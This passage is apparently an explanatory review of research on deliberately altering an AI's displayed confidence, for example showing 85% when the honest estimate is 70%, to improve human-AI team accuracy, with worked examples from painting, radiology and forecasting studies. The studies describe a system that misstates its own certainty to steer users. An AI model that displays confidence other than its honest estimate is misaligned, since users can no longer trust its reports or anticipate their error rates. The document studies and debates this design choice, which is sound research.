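# Deliberately adjusting displayed AI confidence to improve human-AI team outcomes

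## Displayed confidence, calibration and the case for changing it

An AI system that advises a person often attaches a number to its answer, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or an 85% chance that an X-ray shows a lung condition. This displayed confidence, which can also be expressed in words, helps the user decide how much to rely on the advice. The usual standard for the number is calibration, meaning that advice shown with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Researchers disagree about this standard, mostly in work from the 2020s. Some argue that a deliberately altered number can lead people to better decisions than an accurate one. Others defend calibration or look for ways to improve decisions while keeping it.

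Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants to decide which of two art periods, such as Baroque and Romanticism, a painting belonged to. Participants answered by dragging a pointer along a scale with one period at each end and a pure guess in the middle. After they submitted an answer, a marker on the same scale showed the AI's advice, and they could move the pointer again. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time overall, but not whether it was right about the painting they were judging.

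Suppose the system's best calibrated estimate, before any adjustment for the user, is a 70% probability that a painting is Baroque. Normally, the display would put the marker at 70%. Vodrahalli and colleagues argued that people do not fully absorb what 70% means, so the marker should be closer to 100%. They found that participants gave better final answers after seeing more confident advice. The obvious objection is that a marker at 85% overstates the probability that the painting is Baroque, and anyone who takes it at face value will rely on the advice too heavily.

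Earlier findings are mixed on whether calibration matters for human-AI teams. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite several studies in which better calibration improved the joint performance of people and AI. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, cite work by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. The November 2026 preprint *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* traces this tension to the fact that a displayed probability both describes the model's certainty and influences the person who reads it. The probability that best describes the model's certainty is not necessarily the one that has the best effect on the reader.

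### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A display is calibrated at 80% if, in the long run, the advice is right on eight of every ten paintings for which the screen shows 80%. If the advice is right on only six of every ten, the display is overconfident, and if it is right on all ten, the display is underconfident. A single batch of ten is too small to judge calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated system would get exactly eight right in only about three of every ten such batches. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | B = b) = b, meaning that among all cases in which the system's confidence B is b, the outcome Y occurs with frequency b. This confidence refers to the outcome rather than the advice, but it is easy to convert. A 30% chance of rain is 70% confidence in the advice "no rain".

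The most common summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Imagine 100 pieces of advice:

| Displayed confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
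| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. ECE uses absolute gaps, so the overconfidence in the top row and the underconfidence in the bottom row do not cancel. The unaltered advice in the painting study and its three companion tasks had an ECE of 0.074, which Vodrahalli and colleagues describe as roughly calibrated.

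Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, find two main purposes for calibration in the literature. Calibrated forecasts come true at the stated rate, and they let the people who rely on them estimate their losses in advance. For example, someone who acts on 80% advice a hundred times can expect about twenty errors. Altering the displayed confidence removes both benefits unless the user knows how to undo the alteration. Derr and colleagues also deny that any one definition of calibration is the right one, citing an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. Its predicted graduation probabilities did not match actual graduation rates, but pupils in its "high risk" category graduated less often than pupils in the other categories, and school authorities acted on the categories.

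Nalisnick and colleagues stress that calibration also depends on how cases are grouped. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is calibrated across the year, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today.

A calibrated confidence display can still lack discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice. Suppose two systems each advise on ten paintings and get eight right. One shows 80% every time. The other shows 100% on six paintings, all of which it gets right, and 50% on the remaining four, of which it gets two right. Both are perfectly calibrated on these ten, but only the second display shows which four paintings deserve a closer look. Researchers also call discrimination sensitivity or resolution. A standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen piece of right advice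 has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice, with ties counting half. The constant display has an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level, and the varied display has an AUC of 0.875.

Li and Steyvers tested how much an AI's AUC affects the accuracy of the people it advises. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move across a screen, named the most frequent colour, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. For four groups, the AI was right 66% of the time and only its AUC differed. Final human accuracy was 67% with an AUC of 0.50, 69% with 0.76, 73% with 0.89 and 78% with 0.99. A fifth group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but accuracy rose steeply with AUC.

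Recalibration does little for sensitivity because it mostly changes the confidence values while keeping the cases in the same order. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a rain-forecasting model with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed frequencies with a curve that never decreases. The expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

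Deliberate distortion is also a relabelling, and most researchers do it on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% (odds of four to one) has about 1.39, 90% about 2.20 and 99% about 4.60. The scale spreads out the region near certainty, where a small change in percentage points means a large change in the odds. Doubling the log-odds turns 60% into 69% and 80% into 94%, and leaves 50% where it was. The recommended answer never flips, and the cases stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The distortion adds no information about which advice is right, so any benefit must come from how people use the information they already had.

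### The advice-and-revision experiment

Most of the evidence comes from studies designed like the painting task, in which a person answers, sees advice and may revise. This design comes from psychological research on advice-taking and is useful because each person's first answer provides a baseline for the second. In the rain study by Nizri and colleagues, by contrast, participants gave no first answer; they saw a forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had some of their radiologists read the same patient's X-ray with and without AI predictions, at least two weeks apart, so that the doctors would not remember and repeat an earlier reading.

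Researchers measure several outcomes in these experiments. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Confidence in the right answer is the person's final position on the confidence scale, counted as negative if their answer is wrong. Activation is whether the person changed their response at all after seeing the advice. Agreement with the AI can mean choosing the same answer, giving a similar probability, or acting in line with its prediction. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the system.

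One of these measures can rise while another stays the same or falls. A participant whose confidence in the correct period goes from 60% to 90% is no more accurate, because the answer was already right. Someone who would have got nine out of ten paintings right alone, but copies advice that is right on eight, agrees with the advice every time and scores one point lower. Neither agreement nor trust measures appropriate reliance, the goal that most designers state, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

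In real experiments too, one measure can change while another does not. Nizri and colleagues found that one adjusted display brought people's actions more closely into line with the forecasts than the other displays did, while reported trust stayed the same. Among the 227 radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the doctors' assessments and the AI's by 18.3%. It did not improve the doctors' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects offset each other. If the study had measured only movement toward the AI, showing the probabilities would have looked like a success.

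### Why a calibrated number suits an ideal reader

The case for calibration assumes that people use the displayed confidence sensibly. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple model of this, in which the user either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and working alone loses a further λ points for time and effort. If the user working alone is right with probability a, the best policy is to accept whenever the confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a user who is always right when working alone, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. If the AI shows this user 80% when its calibrated estimate is 70%, the user accepts and earns 0.4 points on average, instead of the 0.5 from working alone. For someone who takes the number at face value and acts on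 it correctly, distorting it can worsen the average result but can't improve it.

Users who have their own evidence must combine it with the AI's. By Bayes' rule, the final log-odds should equal the log-odds from the user's evidence plus whatever the AI's signal adds to that evidence. Suppose half of all patients have a certain condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 70% for this patient, and the AI puts it at 80%. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the odds multiply: 7/3 × 4/1 is about 9.3, or a probability of roughly 90%. If both rest on the same shadow in the X-ray, the radiologist's 70% already includes much of the AI's evidence, and 90% is too high. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a user who accounts for this overlap correctly never does worse on average for having seen the AI's prediction. If that user also knew the formula behind a distorted display, they would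 reverse it. The argument for distortion therefore depends entirely on users who fall short of this ideal.

People may respond wrongly to an AI's displayed confidence for several reasons. They may misperceive the number itself. Nizri and colleagues start from the finding in behavioural economics that people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. People may also give the AI too little weight, or overlook the overlap between its evidence and their own. In the radiology study, the model of belief that best fitted the doctors' answers included both of these errors. People may also overrate themselves. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants also moved too little toward the AI, but almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Their response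 to the AI's number was about right. Raising that number can compensate for people giving the AI too little weight or overrating themselves, though in the second case only indirectly.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibrated AI confidence can mislead even an unbiased, rational decision-maker who knows things the AI does not, as a doctor may about a patient. Acting whenever the AI's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold is optimal if the decision depends on that number alone, but may not be once the person's own confidence also enters the decision.

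### From alarm thresholds to AI advice

The idea of tuning a machine to its user is older than modern AI. Flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms rely on alarms that alert a human operator when a process seems abnormal. Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Engineers usually chose the threshold that best balanced the two for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled alarm and operator as two detectors with noisy, partly correlated evidence, and found that this threshold does not give the pair its best performance. The better threshold depends on how the operator monitors the process and on their workload. An operator too busy to investigate most alerts may need a different threshold from one who can check them all.

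Bansal and colleagues applied a similar argument to machine learning. They trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of the classifier's own accuracy, assuming the accept-or-solve user described above. On hospital data for predicting patient deaths, a linear model trained this way lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and raised the team's expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the payoff computed from actual right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765, which weakens the result. The study also had no human participants, and modelled the user with a formula that treats the AI's confidence as accurate. It supports training an AI for the team, but provides no evidence for showing people a number other than the AI's actual confidence estimate. Vodrahalli and colleagues did show people a different number. They fitted a model of how people respond to advice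 and changed the displayed confidence without changing the AI.

### Three ways to change the display

Discussions of "miscalibrated" or "human-centred" confidence often conflate three interventions that affect calibration differently. Evidence for one does not support the others.

A designer can distort the displayed confidence in the same way for every user, so that a calibrated estimate of 70% always appears as, say, 85%. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this with a single curve, chosen to produce the best final answers. Nizri and colleagues instead aimed to make users perceive the calibrated estimate correctly. If people perceive 90% as 80%, the method shows 90% when the calibrated estimate is 80%. In both cases, the displayed number no longer matches how often the advice is correct.

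A system can also condition the displayed number on the user's own confidence. For the paintings marked 70% Baroque, suppose that the participant already leans toward Baroque half the time, and that the painting is Baroque in 90% of those cases and 50% of the rest. A display of 70% is then calibrated over all the paintings but wrong for each half. A system that first asks for the participant's view can show 90% or 50% instead, so two people may see different numbers for the same painting without either number being false. Calibration within each such group is a form of multicalibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it ensures human-alignment, the property that the true chance of an outcome never falls as the AI's and the person's confidence in it rise. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect human-alignment can help people learn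 the best decision rule more efficiently.

The remaining option is to keep the numbers calibrated and change how much detail the user sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose merging the AI's signals into fewer levels, which they describe as "modifying signals without deception". If a system has equally many cases at 70% and at 90%, it can show 80% for all of them, and the advice will be right 80% of the time. In the fact-checking study, the designer could disclose the AI's assessment in full, reduce it to three levels like a traffic light, withhold it, or let the AI decide the case without a person. Merging levels loses detail, since a user who sees 80% can no longer tell a 70% case from a 90% one.

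## Models of how people weight AI advice

A designer who wants to show an AI confidence of 85% instead of 70% has to predict how people will answer when they see 85%. Behavioural models use a person's first answer, the AI's answer and the displayed confidence to predict the person's final answer, or the probability of each possible final answer. The choice of model matters because using different models can lead a designer to make opposite changes to the same display.

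### Weight of advice

The simplest summary of a person's reaction is the weight of advice, a common measure in the psychology of advice-taking:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a participant puts the chance that a painting is Baroque at 40%, sees the AI's marker at 80% and moves to 60%, the weight of advice is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40% gives 0, moving to 80% gives 1, and dropping to 30% gives −0.25.

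The formula includes the initial answer because a final answer of 78% could come from someone who changed their answer a lot or from someone who started at 76%. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) adopted weight of advice after two experiments that had measured only the distance between participants' predictions and a model's. By that measure, participants had followed a simple, transparent model no more closely than a complex black box.

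The weight-of-advice ratio can become very large or undefined when the advice is close to the first answer. A participant who starts at 78%, sees 80% and moves to 84% has a weight of 3, and for someone who starts at exactly 80% the ratio is undefined. Researchers usually cap its size at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped it at 5 to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice. The measure can also miss changes in certainty. A shopkeeper who forecasts sales of 100 units may become surer after hearing the same forecast from an AI, but the forecast stays at 100. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, therefore measure how advice changes the whole range of outcomes a person considers possible.

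Averaging weights across participants causes a more serious problem, because groups with the same average weight can differ in accuracy. For example, ten participants might all start at 40% Baroque and see advice at 80%. If all ten move to 60%, the average weight is 0.5 and all ten choose Baroque. If five stay at 40% and five move to 80%, the average weight is still 0.5, but only five choose Baroque. When the painting is Baroque, accuracy is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

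In *Decline, Adopt or Compromise?*, Himmelstein (2022) found three clusters of people in every study examined: those who ignored the advice, those who adopted it outright, and those who settled somewhere in between. Himmelstein's model treats declining and adopting as quick, low-effort choices, and only those who compromise as averaging their own opinion with the advice.

### The activation-integration model

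Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues developed a similar two-stage model from experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people, but both groups saw the same advice. They counted participants as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length, which was the width of its knob.

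The label affected how often people changed their responses. For paintings, 52.3% of responses changed after "AI" advice and 46.0% after "human" advice. For sarcasm, where participants expected people to outperform an AI, the order reversed, with 34.0% changing after "AI" advice and 39.8% after "human" advice. Among people who changed their response, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels in the size of the change in any of the four tasks. They concluded that people first decide whether to use the advice (activation) and then how much to change their response (integration), and that the source of the advice affects only activation.

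Displayed confidence also affects activation. In a regression across the four tasks, a rise of one standard deviation in the advice's confidence multiplied the odds of moving by about 1.24. People moved less often if they were already confident or if their first answer agreed with the advice. The estimated effect of the advice's confidence on the size of the move was tiny, but this is misleading because the regression measured whether people became more or less sure of their first answer. Confident advice raises that measure when it agrees with the person and lowers it when it disagrees, and a single coefficient averages the two effects.

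Vodrahalli and colleagues needed a model that could handle such interactions for their study of uncalibrated displays. They fitted two small neural networks to 7,871 responses from 246 people who had received AI advice on the same four tasks. Activation rates ranged from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities. Both networks used 12 inputs, including the person's confidence in their first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the answer and advice agreed, and personal details such as age and sex.

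The activation network estimates the probability that a person will change their response. It distinguished changed from unchanged responses with an AUC above 0.81 on people whose data the researchers had not used to fit it. The integration network estimates the size and direction of the change, and the researchers trained it only on responses that had changed. On test data, it explained 73% of the variance in those changes, with a typical error of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 12.5 percentage points of probability.

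Running the two stages in sequence predicts a participant's final answer. Suppose a participant starts at 40% Baroque and sees 80%. If the activation network gives a 50% chance of moving and the integration network predicts a move of 25 points, the participant ends at 65% half the time and at 40% the other half. If showing 95% instead raises the chance of moving to 60% and the size of the move to 35 points, the participant chooses Baroque 60% of the time instead of 50%. If paintings like this one are Baroque in 80% of cases, expected accuracy rises from 50% to 56%. The entire gain comes from activation, because a move to 65% was already enough for the participant to choose Baroque.

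The same mechanism also applies to bad advice. The fitted activation network predicts that people are most likely to shift their answers when the advice is confidently wrong, because most people start with the right answer and confident disagreement unsettles them. If only 40% of the paintings in the example were Baroque, the stronger display would lower accuracy from 50% to 48%.

Two features of the data complicate these predictions. Someone whose slider is already at the end of the scale cannot move further when the advice agrees, so the model counts some convinced users as people who did not react. Participants also saw the same advice on each question, apart from a little random noise, and the advice was generally more confident on easier questions. The difficulty of the question may therefore explain part of any difference in how people respond to 90% and 60% confidence. A designer who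 raises the displayed confidence on a hard question does not make the question easier, so users may not respond as the model predicts.

### How people read the displayed number

The activation-integration model goes straight from the screen to the answer, without estimating what people take a displayed 80% to mean. The linear-in-log-odds (LLO) model describes this intermediate step:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

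Here c is the displayed confidence and v is the user's estimate of the probability that the advice is right. With an intercept b of 0 and a slope w of 1, the user's estimate equals the displayed confidence. The intercept represents baseline trust, and a positive value raises the user's estimate at every level of displayed confidence. The slope represents sensitivity to the displayed number. With a slope below 1, a user sees less difference between 60% and 90% than the display shows. With a slope of 0, the user ignores the number, and with a negative slope, the user treats higher confidence as a sign that the advice is less likely to be right.

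Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, fitted this model to 200 people in a variation on their coloured-dots task in which participants only judged whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants began with an estimated average intercept of 0.60 and slope of 0.69. With these values, a person treats a displayed 50% as 65%, 70% as 77% and 99% as 98%. Below the crossover, at about 87%, the average participant gave the AI too much credit, and above it too little.

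A version of the model that also let the intercept and slope change with feedback correctly predicted participants' judgements on 75% of trials, compared with 50% for chance. The experiment shows how people interpret a number when they have no evidence of their own. In most uses of AI advice, people have some evidence, so a model must also describe how they combine it with the advice.

### Underweighting and double-counting in radiology

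The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives the most detailed estimates of how experts combine AI advice with their own evidence. Radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with AI predictions based only on the X-ray. For each possible medical condition, they estimated its probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

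To explain why the AI did not help on average, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula from the economist David Grether:

log-odds of final belief = (weight on AI) × (log-odds added by the AI) + (weight on self) × (log-odds of own belief)

An ideal radiologist gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own belief, and counts only what the AI adds to the evidence they already have. The researchers estimated the actual weights from 11,420 pairs of assessments, in which 68 of the radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI. The weight was 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own belief. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same image. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

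A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight moves toward the right answer but stops short, so seeing the AI's estimate still helps. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own, however, can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI, which has analysed the same shadow more accurately, puts it at 40%. If the AI's estimate already includes everything the radiologist knows, the right answer is 40%.

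A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source instead takes its 40% as further evidence for the condition, because it is well above the usual 20%. The radiologist therefore counts the shadow twice, multiplying odds of 1.5 by (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8), or about 2.7, to get odds of 4, a probability of 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the error is smaller, but the radiologist's belief still moves in the wrong direction, from 60% to about 65%.

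The radiologists' actual answers follow this pattern. When the AI showed probabilities between 20% and 60%, their own estimates rose on average, whereas an ideal reader's would have fallen. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by how ignoring the overlap would affect the update. In 22.5% of assessments, it would change the update's direction, and seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists 4.2 percentage points further from the reference diagnosis. In another 25.1%, the direction would still be right and the update would not be too large, and radiologists moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, the direction would be right but the update could be too large, and they moved 3.2 points further away.

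### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

Economists call this double-counting "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it mathematically, with a person estimating an unknown quantity such as next month's sales. The person and the AI each average several clues, some of which they share. The overlap λ is the proportion of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses four clues and the person knows three of them, λ is 0.75. The person knows how reliable each source is but wrongly treats all four of the AI's clues as new.

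The strength of each source is its precision, the inverse of its variance. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's, and let T be their sum. The person's expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) without the AI. With the AI it is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term would be the total error if the evidence really were separate, and the second is the error added by overlap. For example, with τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and a fairly weak AI (τ_A = 0.5), the person's error without the AI is 0.50. The AI reduces it to 0.44 if the overlap is 0.25, but increases it to 0.52 if the overlap is 0.75.

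Amin and colleagues assume that people get everything right except the overlap, λ. They prove that the AI always helps such a person when λ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1.0 in the example with an overlap of 0.75. They also argue that λ stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it draws on the same pool of information. For example, a better AI trained on the same kind of X-rays would be more accurate, but its evidence would overlap just as much with the radiologist's. The radiologists also gave the AI much too little weight, which the model does not account for.

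### Using the same weight every time

People also make mistakes when they know something the AI does not. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe "naïve advice weighting", in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight each time whether or not they have useful private information.

For example, a shop manager might forecast sales of 160 umbrellas and 160 lamps, while an algorithm forecasts 100 of each. The manager knows that an outdoor festival will raise demand for umbrellas, but the algorithm does not account for it. The manager has no special knowledge about lamps. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives 130 for each product, which is probably too low for umbrellas and too high for lamps. A weight of 0.5 may therefore be a sensible average across the two products but wrong for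 each.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information reduced error by 34%. For example, someone who knew about a festival could start at the algorithm's prediction of 100 umbrellas and add more. These interventions gave people a better way to decide when to depart from the algorithm, which changing its stated confidence would not do.

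### What each model implies for the display

The models lead to different displays even for the same honest estimate, meaning the system's calibrated probability before any adjustment for the user.

| Model | Main error | Display that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-integration | Many people do not react | More confidence, where the AI is more reliable than the people it would persuade |
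| LLO, with the average starting values of Li and Steyvers | People overrate modest confidence and underrate very high confidence | 76% for an honest 80%; 97% for an honest 95% |
| Underweighting, with the radiologists' weight of 0.26 on the AI | People give the AI too little weight | 83% for an honest 60%, if the evidence is separate and the condition affects half of patients |
| Correlation neglect | People count shared evidence twice | Less confidence, or no advice, when the AI is weak and the overlap is large |
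| Naïve advice weighting | People ignore how much their private information is worth | No single adjustment |

The numbers come from different tasks, so they are not competing estimates for the same group of users. Under the model that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted, displayed confidence should be raised, but under the LLO values from the dot experiment, it should be lowered slightly at 80%. "People respond imperfectly to AI confidence" is therefore too vague a reason for making a display more confident.

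Correlation neglect can justify a much larger reduction in displayed confidence. Amin and colleagues take the AI's signal as given, but their formula extends easily to a display that misstates the signal's precision. In the example with an overlap of 0.75, suppose the AI presents its precision as 0.15 instead of 0.5. The person then gives it less weight, and the expected error falls from 0.52 to 0.49, slightly below the error without the AI. Their own suggestions are to train AI systems to predict what people miss and to help people recognise shared evidence.

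In the radiology example, the right number to display depends heavily on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's. The radiologist believes 60%, the AI's honest estimate is 40%, and the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. If the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist knows, it would have to show about 1% to bring the final belief down to the correct 40%. If the two have entirely separate evidence, the correct belief is 80%, and the AI would have to show about 93%. A curve that turns every 40% into the same displayed number therefore cannot be right in both cases. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would keep using the same weights after seeing such extreme numbers. Based on their estimates, Agarwal and colleagues instead favour giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who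 does not see its prediction.

### One person, an expert or a new task

A model that predicts the average response well can still predict individual responses poorly. In the dot experiment, the standard deviation of people's starting slopes was 1.8, more than twice the average of 0.69. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about a third of participants began with a negative slope, meaning they took higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. For them, a more confident display would have the opposite of its intended effect. This estimate is uncertain because it describes people's beliefs before any feedback, but it suggests that a curve fitted to the average would fit many users poorly.

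The weights also differed from one radiologist to another, and seeing the AI improved the average accuracy of 48% of them. Agarwal and colleagues cite one later analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted the AI's effect on a doctor, and another in which doctors who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues tested whether their two-stage account holds for experts by asking 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy photographed skin lesions. The advice came from a real, roughly calibrated image classifier that was right on 83.3% of the cases. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0% among dermatologists who received advice labelled as AI. As with the crowdworkers, they were more likely to change their response when the advice was more confident, and less likely when they were confident in their own first answer.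 But they changed only about 30% of their responses, compared with 52% for crowdworkers judging paintings, and more experienced dermatologists changed theirs less often. A model fitted to crowdworkers might therefore include the right influences on dermatologists but greatly overestimate how often they change their responses.

The effect of displayed confidence also depends on how accurate people believe the system is. In a further experiment with paintings, the same researchers told different groups that identical advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. More confident advice made people in the 65% group more likely to change their answers, but had no significant effect in the 95% group. A display tuned for users who think a system is only moderately accurate may therefore do little once they think highly of it. The effect of confidence carried over better between countries. Among roughly 200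 participants from the UK and 200 from Asia, more confident advice again raised activation, though somewhat less than in the United States.

There is less evidence about how well these models work on new tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their activation network on new people, but everyone had answered the same 32 questions in each task, so the test does not show how well the network would predict reactions to new questions. Activation rates also ranged from 35% to 56% across four fairly similar tasks, so a designer would need new data before using the model in a clinic or an office.

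The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky is more encouraging for designers who stay with one task. Without a detailed model of how each person thinks, their method accurately predicted how well people and AI would perform under ways of sharing the work that were not used to fit it. However, Amin and colleagues point out that the method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI's signal, an assumption that usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence.

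## Choosing the displayed confidence to maximise team accuracy

A designer with a model that predicts people's final answers can simulate many ways of displaying confidence and keep the one that leads to the best predicted answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this with the activation-integration model, which predicts whether a person reacts to advice and then how much they change their answer. They tested the chosen display on people, and the result is the main source of the claim that an AI can help its users more by overstating its confidence.

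### A curve with two settings

The method starts from the honest estimate, written as log-odds A. For a painting that is either Baroque or Romantic, A is positive when the AI favours Baroque and negative when it favours Romanticism. The screen then shows

g(A) = sigmoid(sign(A) × (α|A| + β))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. The designer chooses non-negative values for α and β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the unadjusted estimate.

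Raising β adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer the AI favours. With α = 1 and β = 1, the odds shown are always about 2.7 times the honest odds:

| Honest estimate | Log-odds | After adding 1 | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.10 | 89% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 96% |

The formula adjusts the absolute value of A and then restores its sign, so a 60% chance of Romanticism becomes an 80% chance of Romanticism. Adding 1 to A directly would shift the displayed confidence toward Baroque for every painting.

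A positive β also creates a gap in the middle of the scale. With β = 1, every marker shows at least 73% confidence. A painting that the AI rates 51% likely to be Baroque is displayed as 74% likely, and one it rates 49% likely is displayed as 26%, although the AI's estimates for the two paintings differ by only two percentage points.

The other setting, α, stretches or compresses the differences between cases. An α of 2 turns 90% into 99%, and an α of 0.5 turns it into 75%. The two settings can work in opposite directions. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the display overstates honest estimates below about 88% and understates those above it.

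Vodrahalli and colleagues' curve had a large β, and so a large jump at the midpoint. They took this to mean that advice is of little use to people until it reaches a certain level of confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives an example of the change participants saw, in which a certainty of 70% became 80%.

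### What the search minimises

Vodrahalli and colleagues first fitted the two networks of the behaviour model and then froze them, so that only α and β could change. For every response in their data, they knew the person's first answer, the AI's honest estimate and the truth. Given a candidate curve, the networks supply the probability p that the person moves and the answer they would move to. The expected loss for that response is

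(1 − p) × loss of the first answer + p × loss of the answer after moving

The loss here is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.36 if they gave it 70% and 1.20 if they gave it 30%.

For the participant from the previous section who starts at 40% Baroque, a marker at 80% gives a 50% chance that they move to 65%, and a marker at 95% gives a 60% chance that they move to 75%. Moving the marker from 80% to 95% lowers the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.64 if paintings like this one are Baroque 80% of the time, but raises it from 0.74 to 0.84 if they are Baroque only 40% of the time. The search adds up these losses over all the responses and adjusts α and β in small steps until the total stops falling.

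The finished curve uses only the AI's estimate as input. It doesn't use the user's first answer or personal details, so every user sees the same display for the same estimate. The designer needs access only to the AI's output, not to its inner workings.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their aim as maximising the accuracy of the final answer, but log loss also falls when people become surer of a right answer and rises when they become surer of a wrong one. The search could therefore select a curve that makes people surer over one that corrects more of their mistakes.

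Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated the effect of the curve with the frozen networks. With advice that was right 79% of the time, as in their original data, the curve raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The gain rose to 3.1 points when they altered the advice to be right 85% of the time, and fell to 0.7 points at 75%.

### The tests in the United States and Britain

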